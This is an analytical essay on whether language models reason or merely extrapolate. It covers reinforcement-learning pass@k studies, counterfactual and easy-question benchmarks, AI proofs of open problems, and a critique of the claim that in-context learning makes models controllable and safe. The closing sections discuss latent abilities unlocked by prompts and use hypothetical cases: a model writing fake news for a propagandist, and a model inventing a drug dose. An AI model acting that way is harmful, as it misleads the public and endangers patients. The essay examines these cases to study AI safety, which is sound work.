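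In Zhou's explanation, a group in which every solution fails does nothing to preserve the model's small chance of solving that problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same weights, and that chance may fall too low for a correct solution to turn up.

To test this, Zhou ran the base model eight times on each training problem. On problems it failed every time, the algorithm stopped rewarding answers and instead penalised the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Accuracy rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, the number of rarely solved problems that the model lost fell from an average of 654 to 91. This is good evidence that the narrowing is largely a side effect of the usual training method, at least in the one model family Zhou tested.

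After training, pass@256 was higher than the base model's, although Zhou does not claim that the method finds new kinds of solution. The increase may just mean that rare solutions became more common. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of solving it within 256 tries rises from 23% to 92%.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that a loss somewhere is unavoidable under certain assumptions. The proof treats a model as choosing among a fixed list of strategies, where strategy j starts with a share wⱼ of the tries and succeeds on a fraction fⱼ of problems. After an amount of training τ, its share is proportional to

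wⱼ × e^(τ fⱼ)

The strategies' shares must add up to 1, so one strategy's share can grow only if another's shrinks. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any gain in accuracy makes the model worse at some problem. This does not hold if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". Liu's mathematics assumes that the list of strategies is fixed from the start, and a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero however long the training lasts. This describes training that only redistributes existing strategies, but doesn't show that real training is limited to that.

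### Borrowing a few words from the trained model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trained model's advantage comes from a small number of choices. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

They then had the two models write solutions together. The base model supplied each token unless the trained model's most probable next token differed from its own, in which case the trained model supplied it. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.44%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

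The first borrowed word was always "Alright". When the researchers made the base model begin with this word and write the rest itself, accuracy rose to 13.23%, which was 35% of the way to the trained model's accuracy. "Alright" contains no mathematics and gives no example to learn from, so about a third of the improvement came from an ability the base model already had. The base model often began by calculating, whereas the trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Text that opens like this presumably tends to continue with slower, more careful working.

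The later choices added more, another 5.2 points, and were much harder to imitate. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per solution and the base model hardly ever did, so the researchers tried inserting "Wait" into the base model's solutions at fixed kinds of places. Accuracy fell to 4.48%. The trained model used "Wait" at more useful moments. In one successful solution, it wrote "Wait" just after adding 404 and 405, then checked for double-counting. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording rather than pauses like "Wait".

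The 4% figure understates what training contributed. A chess player who got a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 would win many more games, and nobody would say the player had already known how to find those moves. The base model could evidently carry out a line of working once the trained model had steered it there, but it was bad at noticing when a total needed checking, which is a large part of doing mathematics.

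At 256 tries the base model solved 61.64% of the problems and the trained model 61.40%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. Together they solved 67.50%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result suggests that a trained model's own pass@256 understates how useful its choices are, because the trained model also writes less varied solutions. Zhang and colleagues say the result does not show that training creates lines of reasoning the base model lacked.

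### Longer training and new combinations

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model if training lasts long enough. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that prolonged training in *ProRL* let the model solve some problems that the base model had not solved even with extensive sampling. *AuXSpec* (2026) adds that the gains were reportedly largest where the starting model was weak.

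The *AuXSpec* experiments, in which a model with 27 billion parameters turned descriptions of programs into formal specifications, had a similar result. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing at 256 tries, so the starting model might have solved more of those problems with more tries. But the trained model solved more problems in eight tries than the starting model did in 256.

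These results need not contradict Yue and colleagues. In a blog post on their own experiments, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that base models catch up with trained ones only on tasks where they already do well with repeated tries. Popular mathematics tests are such tasks for many base models, so training can add little there when models get many tries.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used made-up functions on strings of letters to test whether a model can learn something it could not do before. One function might reverse a string and another might repeat it, so applying both to "abc" gives "cbacba". The model first learned the functions one at a time. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled it to apply combinations it had not seen, including chains of three or more. The skill carried over to a different task as long as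 the model knew that task's basic operations. Neither ordinary next-token training on the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions had any of these effects.

Other experiments agree that models can learn to combine skills, but only under some conditions:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked mathematics problems and tested them on chains of three. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.
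- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a number puzzle in which the model must reach a target by combining given numbers. Training helped with longer puzzles and with new forms of solution, but some forms remained difficult.
- In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, yet mostly failed when a problem needed both. They stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy.
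- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain problems only if earlier training had included some short chains.

The failure in *OMEGA* is not surprising, because its training never rewarded a combination. *Select and Improve* is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' findings, as the paper acknowledges, because its training did reward longer chains. Perhaps the model never completed a chain without those earlier examples and so had no successes to learn from.

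The most direct evidence for new methods comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who trained a small transformer from scratch and so knew everything in its pretraining data. Each step in that data shortened a string by applying one rule, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The test problems required the model to reduce a long string to a single letter, and the harder ones could not be solved one rule at a time within the 256-token limit. During reinforcement learning, the model began to combine steps, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems of this kind within 16 tries.

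They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, in 16 tries, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. They also tested it on a simplification that training had never required, which it applied correctly on seven of nine circuits.

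With a higher length limit, the starting models could presumably have finished many of these problems one step at a time, so training gave them a faster method for problems they already had the means to solve. That method is still something new, just as people who become good at algebra learn to do several steps at once. Abdulsalam and colleagues write, "The base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures." But the model never reliably developed the shortcuts if its pretraining data rarely contained several shortening steps in a row.

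### Adding a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to help models learn from problems that give no signal. In each of three rounds, they ran the model 256 times on every training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A stronger teacher model then wrote detailed solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the researchers trained the model on the solutions before continuing with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, the new models solved 226. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the new models must also have failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

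The gain is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning because the method also used a teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's solutions, raises pass@k even at large k. Cai and colleagues used far fewer solutions than distillation normally does, but they compared only the starting model, ordinary reinforcement learning and the full method. They did not test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, which would have shown how much each contributed.

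In Cai and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B initially solved 23.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12.2% of the 2025 ones in 256 tries, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 36.7% in both years. The low starting scores are puzzling because Zhang and colleagues got 68.33% from a base model of the same family and size on the problems from 2022 to 2025. The two sets of problems overlap but are not identical, and the prompts and settings may have differed, but a gap this large suggests that a base model's measured limit depends heavily on how researchers test it. Qwen3-8B might have started so low because of the format of its answers or a lack of space, and training could fix either without making it better at mathematics.

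All of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, and none compared a frontier model with its own base version. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that continued scaling, or training in which a model acts and gets feedback over many turns, might produce new reasoning. A base model seems very unlikely to find one of the recent AI proofs of open problems in 256 tries, but outsiders cannot check this without access to the base models.

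### Whether one success in 256 counts as an ability

Yue and colleagues count a model as able to solve a problem if any of its attempts succeeds, which is a lower standard than people usually apply. A student who gets a problem right once in 256 attempts, and cannot tell which attempt was right, has not learned to solve it.

Still, a base model that finds a solution once in 256 tries has already eliminated nearly all the possible wrong answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random text would match a particular 20-token solution once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. Picking out the base model's correct attempt takes only 8 bits of information, because 2⁸ = 256. That is very little by the measure Vergara-Browne and colleagues use, which is how much information someone has to add to a model to get a given performance.

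But those 8 bits select an answer to only one problem. Each new problem needs another 8, supplied by someone who can recognise a correct answer. A trained model that solves new problems on the first try needs neither, so training has put a general way of making better choices into its weights. How much this helps depends on the task. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a base model 256 times and keep the program that passes, but a patient who asks for medical advice 256 times gets conflicting answers and has no way to choose between them.

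A model that fails a task 256 times may still be able to do it. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 independent failures, the model's success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Reporting how often a model succeeds, and with what prompt, is therefore more informative than saying that it has or lacks an ability.

Lu and colleagues' thesis has problems under either standard. Their argument began with the finding that base models do little better than guessing on reasoning tasks unless the prompt contains examples. If one success in 256 is enough, Yue and colleagues' base models could solve competition problems without examples, which the researchers deliberately left out of the prompts. Those models also had no instruction tuning that could have taught them to turn a question into a substitute for examples. If an ability has to be reliable, then reinforcement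 learning does add abilities, and it adds them by changing the weights.

Supporters of the thesis could answer that newer base models are extending familiar patterns, since they have presumably seen far more worked mathematics than GPT-3 had. They could add that a model's own words become part of its context, so "Alright" works like a prompt that the trained model has learned to write for itself, and each later choice selects the pattern for the next stretch of working. This fits context-directed extrapolation, the newer version of the thesis, quite well. But the patterns would then have to include methods for checking a total and for combining several steps into one, and it is hard to see what the claim that models do not reason would still rule out.

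## Performance on unfamiliar and unsolved problems

If language models only extend patterns from their training data, they should do worst where those patterns help least. Some researchers have looked for such cases by changing one detail of a familiar task. In 2026, OpenAI took another approach and gave a model thousands of unsolved problems. Current models still get some very easy questions wrong, but they have also proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

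### Between parrots and reasoners

Bonial and colleagues offer context-directed extrapolation as an alternative to two other views. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others, and only produce the next most likely word. The other is that large models have developed advanced, humanlike reasoning.

One piece of evidence against the view that language models only parrot their training data is an experiment with a made-up phrase, "winking at pringles". Researchers defined it once as indulging in frivolity, and models then interpreted it correctly in new sentences. The models cannot have learned this meaning in training, so they must have taken it from the prompt.

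Bonial and colleagues explain what models still lack using a scheme that educators use to classify what students can do with their knowledge. At the level called Remember, a student can recite the definition of a verb. At Understand, the student can explain what a verb is, give examples and recognise whether a familiar word is one. At Apply, the student can use this knowledge on new material without anyone pointing out the relevant generalisation, as a linguist does when working out which words in an unfamiliar language are verbs.

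Bonial and colleagues argue that models reach the Understand level of Bloom's taxonomy but not the Apply level. When a prompt contains examples, the person who chose them has already found the pattern they share, and the model only has to follow it. They conclude that models cannot use in-context learning to reason in ways that a user has not clearly demonstrated.

They predict that a model's scores on Apply-level tests will vary a lot when its training data offer only weak or ambiguous patterns, even if it does well at the lower levels. They also predict that prompt changes that keep the task's meaning will affect the answers more than changes that keep the surface form but disrupt the cue that selects which pattern the model uses. As written, the second prediction looks backwards, because if the cue selects the pattern, disrupting it should affect the answers much more than a harmless rewording.

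If a model still performed at the Apply level when no pattern from training could help, they would consider their account "incomplete".

The theory covers only text-only models and excludes tools and agents, which act in steps and get feedback. This is reasonable, because a model that runs a program to add two numbers shows little about its own arithmetic. But it also means the theory doesn't cover many of the systems people use in 2026.

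### Base 9 and apple pie

In ordinary arithmetic, 15 + 26 = 41. In base 9, which has no digit 9, sums carry at nine instead of ten. Adding 5 + 6 leaves 2 and carries 1, so 15 + 26 = 42. Someone who understands column addition only has to change the number at which they carry.

Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the largest models then available on a series of counterfactual tasks, which are altered versions of normal tasks. One was to judge what follows from premises that contradict common sense, such as that all cats can fly. Bonial and colleagues report that the models did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the normal ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied on habits specific to the normal versions, which did not transfer.

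Stored results would explain part of the drop. Claude 3.5 Haiku added partly by looking up last digits, and a table for base 10 gives the wrong last digit for 5 + 6 in base 9. But such a table would not explain the sums that models got right in base 9. The models seem to have been able to apply the altered rule, but not reliably. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so the drop is evidence against a general method only if it is larger than the drop in people who know the method.

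In the faux pas test, which psychologists give to children, the child has to spot a social blunder. For example, a guest might tell her host that she dislikes apple pie, unaware that the host has made one for dessert. Shapira and colleagues (2023) found that the best models, two versions of Flan-T5, scored 0.4, while children aged 9 to 11 average 0.82.

Yet models do well on the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child being tested has to realise that Sally will look in the basket. Bonial and colleagues take the difference between the Sally–Anne and faux pas results as a sign that models have no single ability to reason about other minds, only patterns that some questions trigger and others do not. This is plausible, because Sally–Anne stories are common in textbooks and online. But children pass the Sally–Anne test years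 before they can reliably recognise faux pas, so a single ability that was still weak could produce the same difference.

Neither study provides much evidence about the models of December 2026. Flan-T5 came out in 2022, and its largest version has 11 billion parameters. All the models in both studies predate developers' current reliance on reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test of unfamiliar rules, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover how each one works. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 99.9%. MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, points out that OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison ran under less favourable conditions. This difference makes the gap between old and new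 models hard to interpret, but it does not explain a nearly perfect score. Bonial and colleagues could still argue that their theory does not cover this result, because a model that plays a game acts in steps and gets feedback.

### Easy questions that models still miss

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 current models, without tools, on 544 questions that most people find easy. They kept a question only if at least one of several slightly older models had failed it. The questions come in groups of four versions that differ in details such as names or layout. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four versions right on four attempts each, or 16 out of 16.

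OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%, and the five best models averaged 85.8%. On single attempts, Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), so the errors must be concentrated on a few questions that it keeps getting wrong.

People also make mistakes on these questions. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one version from each group, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 90.8% of the answers were right. Someone with that accuracy on every version would get all four versions in a group right only about 68% of the time, if the errors were independent. The 90.8% figure excludes questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. With those included, accuracy was 80.3%. An occasional failure on an easy question therefore cannot by itself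 show that a model does not reason.

People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The puzzle about the books on the shelf is of this kind, and base models' failure on such puzzles was one of the original reasons for thinking that language models do not reason. The models did badly at counting objects in pictures, which people find very easy. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving images. Context-directed extrapolation is a theory about text, so those errors are not evidence for or against it. On the text-only questions, the strict scores of the nine best models ranged from 83% to 97%.

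In 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the testers had changed. The theory would predict this kind of error. For instance, a model given a famous riddle without its key constraint might still produce the textbook answer. Such errors made up less than 1% of all attempts by the 18 models, but most of the questions have no famous version, so the rate on altered riddles alone was presumably higher. The AI model Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors by cause, and a second model agreed with it on the main cause in 84% of cases.

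Small changes to a question also had large effects. In one group of four versions of a spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three versions together produced only 11 failures. A reviewer had confirmed that all four followed the same logic. Models from several companies failed that version, perhaps because they had all learned the same misleading pattern in training or because they all find some detail in it hard to perceive.

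The amount of work a model does before answering also matters. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on questions about images fell by only three points. A model therefore avoids many mistakes on text questions when it works for longer. If the model had no method for these questions and could only give a familiar answer, it is not obvious why extra work would help so much.

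### A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it got results on roughly 9%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a typical result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone, one of which contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

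Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. The problem it concerns can be pictured as colouring the regions of a map from a fixed set of k colours. Each rule links two regions and matches their colours one to one, so choosing a colour for one region leaves exactly one allowed colour for the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one region, following the rules from neighbour to neighbour, and starting again with another colour if there is a clash.

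That method breaks down if even a few rules are impossible to satisfy. Khot conjectured that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is a number of colours k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of map:

- maps on which some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules
- maps on which no colouring satisfies more than a share δ

With ε and δ both at 0.01, the task is to distinguish maps where 99% of the rules can hold at once from maps where at most 1% can. NP-hard means that a fast method for this task would also give fast methods for a vast range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are to solve.

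The Unique Games Conjecture matters because it has consequences for many optimisation problems. In Max Cut, for example, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Proofs in this area usually depend on an error-correcting code, which rewrites a message as a longer string with enough redundancy to reveal errors. The best-known one, the long code, turns one of k possible messages into 2ᵏ bits. Each bit corresponds to one way of labelling the k messages with 0s and 1s, and its value is the label of the true message. To check a string, a noise test picks a labelling at random, flips each label with a small probability ε, and compares the bits for the original and altered labellings.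 A codeword passes with probability 1 − ε, since the two bits differ only if the true message's label flipped. A string that encodes no message should pass clearly less often. It is hard to find a code and a test that guarantee this and also fit the one-to-one rules of a unique game.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. She texted her first reactions to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The proof, she wrote, "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code is recursive and differs from both the long code and the short code, a more compact alternative. Moshkovitz had thought a more natural code, based on half-spaces, might work, and still thinks so. She also needed AI to read the paper because she found it so badly written, with many irrelevant citations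 and no explanation of why earlier results could be used despite known obstacles. A computer has checked a formal version of the proof in the programming language Lean.

The model is unlikely to have taken the idea from a related paper by three researchers at MIT, though it had presumably trained on decades of earlier work, including that of their leader, Dor Minzer. The three had recently proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, and they too had needed a new error-correcting code. According to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), a Chinese account of the race, Minzer heard on 11 September that OpenAI might already have a proof of the full conjecture. The team posted its unfinished 95-page paper three days later.

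The need for a new code suggests that existing research had brought one within reach. But Minzer had been working on related problems for seven years, so that need does not make the AI proof an ordinary extension of known methods.

Other results from the same release look more like recombination. One proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are distributed, never have a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve but presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Mathematicians have also made major advances by combining existing methods, so it is unclear whether this counts for or against reasoning. Kelly and colleagues cite a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which goes much further.

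Some results contradicted what experts believed. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that nothing could do substantially better than a construction based on a square grid. Most specialists agreed. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI asked a language model trained for general reasoning whether Erdős was right, and it found a better arrangement. OpenAI reports that the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. The October release also contains a positive answer to the Unitary Synthesis Problem, which Aaronson helped pose in 2007. Most people in his field had expected a negative answer.

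In these cases the model's training text favoured the wrong answer. A system that only followed that text would have tried to prove Erdős right. The model may also have tried this and failed, but the prevailing opinion did not constrain it in the way that the usual meanings of labels often constrained older models.

### Agents, tools and the 2024 forecast

Bonial and colleagues could reply that none of this counts against their theory, because they exclude agents from it. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's announcement does not list the agent's tools.

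Tools might account for some of the success, since a program can search thousands of small cases and a proof checker can reject a faulty argument. But an agent can test a new code only after something has proposed it, and in a system built around a language model, the proposal most likely came from the language model. The single prompt also matters, because Bonial and colleagues hold that the person who supplies the generalisation does the real reasoning. If they are right, a prompt that supplied the new code would have left the model with little to do, but there is no sign that any prompt did so.

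A result from 2025 fits the limits of their theory better. OpenAI's experimental system attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems under the students' time limits, and Scientific American reports that it had no tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Only 26 of the 630 human competitors did better. The problems are new each year, so the model had not seen the solutions. Bonial and colleagues say that applying knowledge involves using what one has already learned to solve an unseen problem, and the Olympiad result seems to be a clear case of that.

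Their scheme of levels makes the proofs even harder to explain. Analyse, Evaluate and Create come above Apply, and Bonial and colleagues treat the order as strict, so a system that cannot apply its knowledge cannot reach the higher levels either. Inventing a code to prove a famous conjecture would ordinarily count as creating something. So either the model had reached Apply, or the order that holds for students does not hold for models. The second is a real possibility, because *Humanity's First Exam* found models that were nearly perfect at deduction but still miscounted coffee mugs. But if the order does not hold, failing simple tests such as faux pas is no longer evidence that models cannot do harder things.

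The October 2026 version of their paper, dated 16 days after OpenAI's release, concludes that existing results support both predictions and that nothing has met the condition for rejecting the theory. It analyses only the invented phrase and the faux pas test in detail, so its conclusion rests mainly on much older models.

In the final version of their study, published in 2024, Lu and colleagues forecast that language models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning. They were wrong about what the models would be able to do. The forecast already looked doubtful after the 2025 Olympiad, and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is complex reasoning by any ordinary standard.

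The forecast could still be correct if it meant only that making models larger, with no other change, would not have produced such reasoning. Nobody can easily check this now, because developers changed their training methods as they enlarged their models. The base models that solved competition problems in repeated tries, without examples in the prompt, are some evidence against even this narrower claim. Most people who read the forecast in 2024 would have wanted to know what future models could do, whichever part of the training was responsible.

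### What would count against extrapolation

Supporters of the theory can still describe the new code as an extrapolation, because the model had learned about recursion, noise tests and many earlier codes, and the prompt indicated which of this knowledge to use. That is probably right, but it would be equally true of Moshkovitz or Minzer, who also learned from earlier work and started from a stated problem.

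The condition that Bonial and colleagues set for rejecting their theory does not solve this problem. Testers would have to rule out patterns from training, but a trained model has nothing else to work with. If a general method of proof counts as such a pattern, no change to a prompt could rule it out, and no success could meet the condition. The October 2026 version makes this harder to avoid because it also includes patterns from post-training. Anything a model discovers by trial and error during reinforcement learning would then count, by definition, as a pattern it merely extrapolates from afterwards.

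To be testable, the theory has to say that models depend on familiar material more than a competent reasoner would. Testers could measure this by giving the same familiar and unfamiliar tasks to models and to people who know the method. If M stands for a model's score and H for people's, the model's extra dependence is

(M_familiar − M_unfamiliar) − (H_familiar − H_unfamiliar)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 99% of sums right in base 10 and 91% in base 9, while people get 97% and 88%. The model lost eight points and people lost nine, so the result would not support the theory. If the model had fallen to 60%, it would have lost 39 points, and its extra dependence would be the 30 points beyond what people lost.

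Comparing base 8 with base 9 would be even more informative, because the two are about equally hard but base 8 is much more common in text about computing. A model with a general method should do about equally well in both, while one that depends on familiar patterns should do better in base 8. The comparison could also show whether any difference shrinks when the model has more time to work, as many errors did in *Humanity's First Exam*.

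Testers would also have to run the same model with and without tools, and use text-only problems so that errors in reading images are not mistaken for poor reasoning. On open problems, a success is stronger evidence if the whole prompt is public, since otherwise a hint from an expert might have supplied the main idea. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results. Testers would also need to compare the solved problems with the unsolved ones, because a model that solves 9% of the problems it attempts may have solved the ones closest to existing work.

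Supporters of extrapolation would have to name, before the test, the patterns they expect the model to extend. For 15 + 26 in base 9, they could name base-10 addition and predict that wrong answers will often be 41. For the Unique Games Conjecture, the long code and the short code were obvious candidates, but the proof used neither.

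## The argument from in-context learning to controllability

Lu and colleagues based a claim about safety on a claim about how language models solve tasks. The safety claim could be false even if the first claim is true. So suppose that in-context learning, memory and skill with language do account for everything a language model can do, including the proofs of 2026.

The group made its safety argument on its project page, in the Bath press announcement and in a policy post by Tayyar Madabushi. Put together, it has six steps:

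1. Apart from recalling facts and using language well, a model solves tasks only through in-context learning.
2. In-context learning needs explicit direction. For all but the most obvious tasks, someone has to give the model clear instructions or examples.
3. So a model does only what its prompt specifies, and does not plan or reason independently.
4. So it has no latent hazardous abilities that could surface unexpectedly.
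5. So its users control it, and its behaviour is predictable.
6. So it poses no existential threat, and people can deploy it without worrying about one.

Tayyar Madabushi explains that following examples implies a lack of autonomy because a model that works this way needs explicit direction. Lu and colleagues write that the absence of emergent reasoning in language models "underscores their user controllability" and removes concerns about latent hazardous abilities. The University of Bath concludes directly from the need for explicit instruction that models "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

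### Needing instructions and doing only what they specify

A model could need instructions and still do things they don't specify. A taxi driver needs a destination from the passenger, but the destination doesn't determine the route or the speed.

Lu and colleagues' own explanation of hallucination illustrates the problem. When a prompt is vague, the model still produces an answer, and much of it depends on patterns from training. Even precise examples don't fully determine the output. In the hidden-rule sum, the model applies the intended rule only because its tendencies resemble those of the person who wrote the examples.

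The step to latent abilities has a different problem. An ability that a model shows only when given the right prompt stays hidden until someone finds that prompt. Lu and colleagues' theory is therefore a reason to expect latent abilities, although it does not imply that any of them are dangerous.

### Abilities that wait for the right prompt

One reader objected in an online discussion of the 2023 preprint that if emergent abilities come mostly from in-context learning, people can reach them by writing better prompts, with little further training. Existing models would then probably have many more undiscovered abilities. The reader thought the paper, if correct, made the situation more concerning and gave reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

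One of the paper's authors replied that the results gave no reason to think models can plan or reason independently of what their prompts explicitly require. The author added that in-context learning seems to become more expressive as models grow, so its growth is predictable and does not imply that "unknowable" abilities such as deception or planning will appear. On this view, the ability to solve a new task with a prompt would not really be emergent either. The two agreed that models compute only when someone prompts them.

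The reader and the author were partly answering different questions. The reader worried about what a clever prompt might get an existing model to do, while the author mainly denied that models will start doing things nobody asked for. But an ability that depends on a prompt is no less dangerous when someone with bad intentions has the prompt, whether or not the ability counts as emergent.

Later experiments support the reader's view that a little text can bring out a lot. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed only a paragraph's worth of information to make an open base model good at school mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues improved another with the single word "Alright". These abilities were harmless, and researchers already suspected that the models had them. The results make it plausible that other abilities are as easy to bring out, but they are not evidence that a model has a hidden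 dangerous one.

The author could have given a stronger reply. If in-context learning works only when a prompt demonstrates the task, then anyone who unlocks a dangerous ability must already know how to demonstrate it. The model would save that person time but add little to their knowledge. This may have been roughly true of base models in 2023. But on Lu and colleagues' theory, a plain instruction can replace the examples after instruction tuning, and a person can instruct a model to do something they don't know how to do, such as prove a theorem.

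The reply about predictable growth is also incomplete. Bonial and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original study, write that in-context learning gains power with scale until it reaches a "critical point" where it can solve a specific task. Suppose its strength is 1 in the first generation of models and rises by 1 with each new generation, and that one task requires a strength of 3.5 and another 7.5. Models can do the easier task from the fourth generation and the harder one from the eighth. Anyone could predict how strong the eighth generation will be, but predicting that it will do the harder task requires knowing the threshold. Steady growth in in-context learning does not show whether researchers can estimate such thresholds in advance.

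### Gurevych's statement and the policy advice

Iryna Gurevych, who led the study at Darmstadt, drew a narrower conclusion. In TU Darmstadt's *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024), she said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". She claimed that evidence does not support the supposed emergence of the complex thinking skills associated with specific threats, and added that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all".

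Developers control the learning process by choosing the training data and rewards, whereas the "user controllability" on the project page refers to control by whoever writes the prompt. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so it provides little direct evidence of how well developers control training. According to a summary of the preprint, the paper even argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback will never fully align a model, because it essentially gives the model a long list of things not to say, which, if correct, is an important limit on developers' control.

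In the Bath announcement, Tayyar Madabushi said it would be "premature to enact regulations based on perceived existential threats", though he considered it important to address existing misuse such as fake news and fraud. In his policy post, he suggests that social platforms could reduce the visibility of posts without verified sources, but acknowledges that this raises free speech problems. He also wants the public to learn that fluent writing is no longer a sign of authority. Both universities advise users to spell out what they want and give examples where possible.

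The advice about fake news makes sense whether or not models can reason. The advice against regulating for existential threats depends on all six steps of the argument and on the view that governments should wait for evidence of a danger before acting. A government could agree that the 2024 study found no dangerous reasoning and still require developers to test later models for it. Even if models need explicit instructions, a person can still explicitly instruct one to do harm.

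Gurevych has since described control as something people still have to secure, at least in science. In a September 2026 newspaper interview, summarised on her research group's page (UKP Lab, *Press coverage*, 2026), she argues that science will be "AI first" and that whether responsibility stays with people will depend on whether they can verify and control these systems.

### Controllable, predictable, obedient, lacking agency and safe

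The Bath announcement puts "controllable, predictable and safe" together, and the argument also relies on models being obedient and lacking agency. A system can have any one of these properties while lacking another:

| Property | Meaning | A case where another property is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The people responsible can determine what the system does | The owner of a chess program can restrict it or switch it off, but cannot predict its moves |
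| Predictable | People can foresee what the system will do | Researchers can predict roughly how often a base model will get rare birthdays wrong, but rewording the question will not give it the right dates |
| Obedient | The system does what the person instructing it asks | A model writes a thousand fake news reports for a propagandist, which is not safe |
| Lacking agency | The system has no goals of its own | A model with no goals invents a drug dose and a nurse relies on it, which is not safe |
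| Safe | The system is unlikely to cause serious harm | A model refuses to write the fake news reports, so it is not obedient |

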